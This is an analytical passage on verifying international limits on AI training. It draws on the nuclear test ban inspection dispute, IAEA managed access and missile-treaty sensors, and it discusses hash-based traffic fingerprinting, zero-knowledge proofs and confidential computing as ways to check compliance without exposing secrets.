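Daley argues that better technology can worsen the trade-off, even though it might be expected to ease it by getting more information from less access. A program that is good at finding a forbidden training run in a set of records will also be good at finding other information in them. The inspected state knows this and hands over less. The other side then has more doubts about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying. Politicians who oppose the agreement can cite the remaining doubts and insist on a stricter standard.

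In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers the minimum access inspectors need to catch cheating. It also lowers the maximum access the inspected state can safely allow, because a rival can extract more from each record. The room for agreement shrinks if the maximum falls faster than the minimum. The maximum is especially hard to judge with AI, since a rival can store today's records and analyse them in a few years with much stronger systems.

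Daley offers this as reasoning and gives no example of talks that failed because a monitor was too good. The history of satellites suggests the opposite. Coe and Vaynman credit them with making the 1972 missile limits possible, though Vaynman, in later work with Volpe, gives more weight to differences between the rockets. But satellites photograph what a state cannot easily hide, so the state does not have to hand anything over. Better satellites would help a monitor find data centres in the same way. Daley's argument is much stronger when the monitor needs to check what the chips inside are doing, because that requires the operator's cooperation.

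### Three inspections or seven

Daley uses the talks on banning nuclear tests as an example of a dispute over how much verification is enough. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). But scientists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake using instruments alone, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites.

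In the test ban talks, the United States first asked for about 20 inspection visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By late 1962 it had lowered its request to eight to ten, and in February 1963 to seven, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. President Kennedy would consider six or even five. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. A misunderstanding made matters worse. After informal talks without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four visits. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

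There were about 100 tremors a year, since a fifth of them was 20. If ten had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen sites at random, three visits would have found at least one test 27% of the time, seven visits 53% and 20 visits 90%. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seismologists could not have said which of these chances was high enough, because that depended on how much a government feared a secret test and how much it wanted a treaty.

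New American data suggested, wrongly as it turned out, that the 1958 experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. Conservative senators demanded a system with no gaps, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with an imperfect one.

In a letter of December 1962, Kennedy tried to ease the fear of spying by offering to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site (Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). The offer did not address Khrushchev's deeper worry. He admitted in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On 15 July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three visits, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty signed that August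 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

Coe and Vaynman treat political quarrels over verification as a result of the trade-off, and Khrushchev's memoirs fit that view. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's work on nuclear verification, treats politics as more of an independent cause. The American side fits Daley better, since officials with the same evidence disagreed about how many inspections they needed. An AI agreement would require a similar decision about how large a secret run inspectors must be able to catch, how reliably and how soon. Opponents could then present any imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement was worthless.

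### What physical readings can give away

For a company with secrets, instruments might seem safer than visits, because telemetry and power readings don't directly show the content of a computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests adding power meters and network monitors to existing hardware, and notes that these could not confirm what the chips were computing.

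However, the protection is incomplete. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of AI models from physical signals, and others in which they reconstructed users' text. A sensor that a rival state installed to recognise training might therefore help that state steal a model. These studies do not show that a slow meter on a large data centre would reveal as much, but a cautious government would want evidence that it wouldn't.

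Recording less detail should limit what inspectors learn besides compliance, and Gargiulo and Kulp could still recognise training at much lower sampling rates. But they did not test how much else a skilled analyst could learn from their readings. A sensor that the verifier owns is harder to fool, but it puts a rival's device inside the building.

### Checking data without reading it

Cryptography offers a way to check records while keeping them secret. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Someone who has only the hash cannot work out the file's contents from it. If they later receive the file, they can recalculate the hash and see whether the file has changed.

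In June 2026 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposed a system for rival states based on this idea:

1. Devices on a data centre's cables copy the traffic and calculate hashes of it.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the original data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed group of computers.
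4. Those computers check the data, for example by repeating the work, and release only an answer in a format both sides have agreed.

The main difficulty is building equipment that both sides trust, because either could hide something in a chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. In their design, an optical splitter copies everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. The device also removes several hidden channels through which an operator could secretly send out the results of secret work. They have specified the device but not yet built a demonstration version, which they expect would take a small team of engineers a few months.

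The design makes it harder to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but does not directly prevent the work. It also requires guards or sensors to make sure the results can't leave another way. The number of hashes might still show how busy a site is, unless the operator added dummy traffic.

False alarms could expose some of the data that the system is supposed to protect. Cankaya acknowledges that a failed check might mean cheating, a random hardware error or a software bug, and that the two sides would need a procedure for disclosing more until they found the cause. The system would screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it screened five million and one honest record in a million failed, the operator would have to explain five failures every day. Each investigation could expose more data, which is a technical version of Daley's feedback loop.

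Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true, for example that a recorded training run stayed below a threshold, without revealing anything else. An article in Lawfare argues that related techniques could let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. Cankaya treats the proofs as a fallback until they mature.

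Zero-knowledge proofs suit some questions much better than others. A computer can count the operations in a recorded run, but determining whether a model is dangerous may require expert judgement or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines checks of this kind and cites earlier work that found limits on how quickly anyone can verify them, even when nothing needs to be kept secret. A proof about a declared run also cannot show that there were no undeclared runs.

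### What has been demonstrated by late 2026

Companies already use some of these methods in less hostile settings. Recent AI chips, for example, offer confidential computing. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a related OpenAI service, Private Safety Processing, that automatically reviews material and passes on only predefined safety signals. The paper argues that users should also be able to inspect each disclosure instead of trusting a filter.

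Daley wants the same for states and calls it "filterability". The inspected party should be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have made a useful start by measuring and reducing the leakage in six limited verification tasks. But Daley notes that this does not show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile government, which would query it repeatedly and combine the answers with its own intelligence.

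The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing is secure against every state. Its experts' views on whether verification hardware could work between governments ranged from possible in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers ordinary inspections of data centres possible now, but cites a judgement that the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. Those audits would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

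No one has publicly tested a complete system against a state that was trying to cheat, or against one that was using it to spy. The parts that work today mostly protect customers from companies. Two rival governments would have far more money than a company, would control the buildings and could tamper with the hardware before it was installed.

### How nuclear inspectors protect secrets

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check compliance without seeing everything at a site. The IAEA's Additional Protocol lets a state arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. The state may restrict what inspectors see, as chemical plants can, but it must let them do enough to provide credible assurance of compliance.

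A state can also turn down individual inspectors. Under paragraph 9 of the 1972 template, the IAEA needs the state's consent to each one and has to propose someone else if the state objects. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's board can take up the matter. The right to refuse gives a state some protection against spies, but it can also weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors, who made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country.

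The right to refuse inspectors would protect a data centre less well than a reactor. An inspector at a reactor leaves with what they remember and the samples the state has agreed to, while a rival can copy a data centre's digital records and pass them to analysts the operator never approved. China might also struggle to find acceptable experts, since many people who understand the largest training runs work for rival American companies.

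Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. The IAEA comes close to this role. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* reports that international institutions carry out nine of 13 types of challenge verification in past agreements, though they account for only 21% of all the mechanisms studied. But a third party can be infiltrated, as the inspection teams in Iraq were. The two governments would jointly control Daley's secretariat, so each would have to trust staff who might be working for the other.

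The best nuclear precedent may be an instrument that checks one narrow fact. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself, and negotiators settled for much less. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors also used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

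For AI, Scher and Thiergart's plan to slow the links between groups of chips comes closest to a check that reveals only compliance, because inspectors would check cables without seeing any code. The size of a training run is harder to check with one measurement. Inspectors have to add up computation over weeks, often at several sites, and each record they add may reveal other information.

Practice can make governments more willing to accept inspection. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* attributes the inspection procedures in New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, to decades of experience with managed access. Inspectors could confirm how many warheads a particular missile carried, which probably neither side would have allowed during the Cold War. But those inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

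Daley proposes starting with national or unofficial trials that measure what a monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Detecting a training run is too late if someone has already copied the finished model. An international group of scientists set an encouraging precedent by spending two decades testing methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but AI negotiators could not wait that long. Trials of AI monitoring would also face a problem that earthquakes did not pose for those scientists. Cankaya points out that a state can practise attacks in secret on a replica of the equipment, and would have good reason not to disclose one that worked.
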